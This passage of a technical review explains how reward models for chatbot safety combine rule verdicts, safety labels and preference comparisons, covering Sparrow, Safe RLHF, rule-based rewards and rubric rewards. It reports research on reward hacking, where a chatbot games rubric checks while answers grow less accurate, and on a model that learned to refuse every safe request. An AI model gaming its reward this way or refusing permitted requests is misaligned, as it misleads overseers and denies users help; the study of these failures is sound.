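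This average can hide a serious violation. Sparrow had 23 rules. If a reply has a 10% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22, the second part of the formula is still 0.90. With a preference score one point above average, that reply gets 0.66 overall, while an average reply that follows every rule gets 0.50. The program would therefore choose the reply with a 90% chance of breaking a rule. Without the root, that reply would score 0.07.

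For reinforcement learning, the team rescaled the preference score and the average rule score, each by its own recent mean and spread, and then added them. Rescaling keeps one score from dominating the other merely because its numbers are larger. It also means that the relative weight of preference and rule-following depends on how much each score happens to vary, rather than on a decision about how much a broken rule matters.

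Annotators who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Training on preferences alone made the replies much more popular but led to more rule violations. Adding the rule scores and including hostile questions in training produced the lowest violation rate. Many of the annotators who compared replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without noticing.

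Specific rules also made the verdicts more consistent. Agreement between annotators (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.53 when the researchers asked about each kind of harm separately and combined the answers, and 0.37 when they asked whether the chatbot had said anything harmful. But when annotators looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered.

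DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules themselves, drawing on published work and advice from an in-house legal expert, and they describe the list as incomplete. Even a complete list would leave some harms undetected, because they appear only across many conversations. For example, a chatbot that usually assumes a doctor is a man may never say anything that an annotator would call a violation. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet reinforcement learning made its answers more stereotyped. On one test of gender bias, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

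### One model trained on both labels

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combines verdicts and comparisons in a single model of harm. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels were used to train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

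For a pair in which annotators ranked answer h as more harmful than answer l, the cost model's loss is

L = −log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s(h) × C(h)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l))

C is the cost of an answer, and s is +1 if annotators labelled the answer unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' costs. The other two terms each depend on one answer's cost, and are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

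Annotators label both replies about the neighbour's barking dog as unsafe, and rank poisoning the dog as more harmful than slashing the tyres. The table gives two sets of costs that fit this ranking equally well.

| Cost of poisoning the dog | Cost of slashing the tyres | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the two labels | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −2.1 | 0.29 | 3.53 | 3.82 |
| 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

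The second row adds 3.1 to both costs. The comparison is the same for both rows, but the second fits the labels much better because it puts both replies on the unsafe side of zero. If annotators had labelled both replies safe, the two totals would be swapped.

Dai and colleagues explain the added terms by imagining an answer on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Calling an answer unsafe then means judging it more harmful than this imaginary one, so a verdict becomes a comparison with a fixed reference point, which ordinary comparisons lack.

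Because the cost has a zero point, it can serve as a limit. The chatbot's training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

where d sets how strict the limit is. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, so nobody has to choose a fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights. Very high and very low ones improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

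The limit applies to the average because it is hard to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, with new comparisons and hostile prompts added during the process, it gave harmful answers to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final chatbot more helpful. Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately may have improved the data too. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

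The comparisons helped improve harmlessness. When the team replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. This may be because a classifier's score changes little when a very harmful answer becomes somewhat less harmful, whereas a ranking rewards every such improvement.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends the plain classifier on two grounds. The first is that a comparison between two harmless answers forces the cost model to give one of them a higher cost. This is true but need not cause an error, because costs of −1 and −2 rank the two answers and keep both below zero. The second is that comparisons outnumber labels, since four answers have four labels but form six pairs. This overlooks that the loss includes both labels every time it includes a pair, so each label appears three times and the six comparisons come with twelve label terms.

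Still, the cost model sometimes puts answers on the wrong side of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives two examples of safe answers that the cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, it classified 95.6% of answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, when the prompts were harder.

### Written rules with fitted weights

Delphi-Hybrid used written rules to correct verdicts on actions. OpenAI has applied rules to a chatbot's answers, with a language model as the judge. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke an example safety policy into simple statements, such as that the answer contains a short apology, that it complies with the request, or that it criticises the user's values. For each statement, the AI judge estimates the probability φ that it is true of a given answer. The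 total reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

where r comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, and the ws are weights for the statements.

To find the weights, the team used comparisons that nobody had to annotate. The policy already says that for a request for criminal advice, a polite refusal is better than a judgemental one, which is better than giving the advice. A language model wrote answers of each kind, and the weights were those that minimised

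max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

over all the pairs. This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the reward model gives a judgemental refusal 2.0 and a polite one 1.5, so the loss is 1.5. If the AI judge is certain that only the first is judgemental, a weight of −1.5 on that statement lowers its total to 0.5 and the loss to zero.

The verdicts here make the policy explicit, while the human comparisons cover qualities that are hard to put into rules. The total still has no zero point, because the weights depend only on differences between answers. To tell whether an answer is acceptable, a developer has to look at the individual checks.

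Mu and colleagues compared three ways of training a chatbot about as large as GPT-4. Team members judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons of helpfulness and safety | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
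| Helpfulness comparisons plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but not the greatest safety. Their advantage over the human safety data came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, so a developer who thought one unsafe answer was worse than several needless refusals might prefer the human data in the second row. The rules scored only 1.3 points higher than training on helpfulness alone.

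Comparisons can also fail to convey a policy, as the human data shows. After the first attempt, the chatbot refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had ranked many refusals as good answers to dangerous requests but too few as bad answers to safe ones, so the reward model learned to score refusals highly in general. The 84.7% comes from a second attempt, after the team added bad refusals by hand. Rules penalise a needless refusal as soon as the chatbot produces one.

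Rules also need maintenance. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the AI judge's instructions. The judge's accuracy ranged from 44% with the smallest model they tried to 94% with the largest. Weights set by hand led to more needless refusals than fitted weights. The researchers assumed that the people concerned had already agreed on a policy, and left open how they should reach agreement. They also warn that replacing annotators with a language model reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases.

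A rule can also be irrelevant to the conversation. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about animal protection and a prompt about cybercrime. If an AI judge can only answer "yes" or "no", neither answer makes sense, but its choice still affects the reward.

### Criteria written for each prompt

More recent methods use a separate rubric for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from single overall scores towards small checks, each a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer has some property. Some methods also use comparisons to help write the rubric, deriving criteria from the differences between two candidate answers.

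In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science. Another language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the combined weight of those criteria divided by the combined weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a pitfall 0.9.

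Suppose a rubric for the ignored phone call has four criteria: the reply suggests getting in touch with the friend (essential), considers why the user didn't answer (important), is brief (optional) and doesn't insult the user (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. A reply that insults the user but meets the other three criteria scores 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. A polite reply that suggests ringing back, but is long and doesn't consider the user's reasons, scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. Because the score is a sum, enough small merits can outweigh a serious fault. Safe RLHF's limit allows a similar trade-off, but between different answers rather than within one.

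Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the AI judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which left the judge to decide how to weigh the criteria. Compared with an AI judge that rated answers without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These gains don't show that rubrics work better than comparisons, because the baseline was another AI judge and not a reward model trained on human comparisons.

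A further experiment on HealthBench helps explain the gains.

| How the AI judge set the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model wrote rubrics about as good as people's, but only when it had a reference answer to work from. Medical questions often have a reference answer, but a question about whether to apologise to a friend usually doesn't, so someone would first have to decide what good advice looks like.

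### How chatbots exploit a rubric

A chatbot can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small chatbot on medical and science questions and had three leading models recheck the AI judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models marked as unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the errors, the judge gave credit for one part of a two-part criterion.

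Better checking didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical test with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained chatbot's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original chatbot's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness than the original's, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

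The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. In moral advice, a rubric could reward a chatbot for acknowledging the user's feelings and mentioning the friend's side, without penalising it for giving manipulative advice.

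The overall comparisons revealed faults that nobody had written down as criteria, which is a reason to keep collecting such comparisons. But AI models made these comparisons too. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the models against human experts on individual criteria, so it is less certain that people would share the models' overall preference for the original answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which several leading models draft a rubric and a further step merges their drafts. Ordinary code checks facts such as a date or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and an AI judge handles only the criteria that require understanding language. Few moral criteria would be simple enough for code to check.

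### Verdicts behind a comparison

Verdicts can also determine which answer wins a comparison. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, an AI judge labels each answer separately, and a fixed order of priorities turns the labels into preference pairs. If the supplied text contains the answer to a question, an attempt beats a refusal. Two attempts are compared first on support from the text, then on legal correctness, then on completeness, and the first criterion on which they differ decides the winner. This avoids having to weight the criteria, but a better result on a later criterion can never make up for a worse one on an earlier criterion, so a legally wrong answer with full support from the text beats a correct one with partial support.

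Training on such pairs raised accuracy at choosing the better legal answer by up to 25.6 percentage points. The test pairs came from the same procedure, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to the judge. Accuracy also rose by 16.2 points on a separate test about American housing law, which suggests that the models learned something more general.

Wang and colleagues give a model extra reward when its critique matches a human one. This reward is also a verdict, on the reason for a comparison. The model can earn it only if it also chooses the right answer. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers trained a second model to predict the reward for data without them, and report that this worked about as well as using human critiques for all the data.

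To test whether an AI judge could replace the human critics, they asked it directly whether a critique was sound. On 49 examples they had checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time. When it could compare the critique's main points with those in a human critique, it was right 92% of the time. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.
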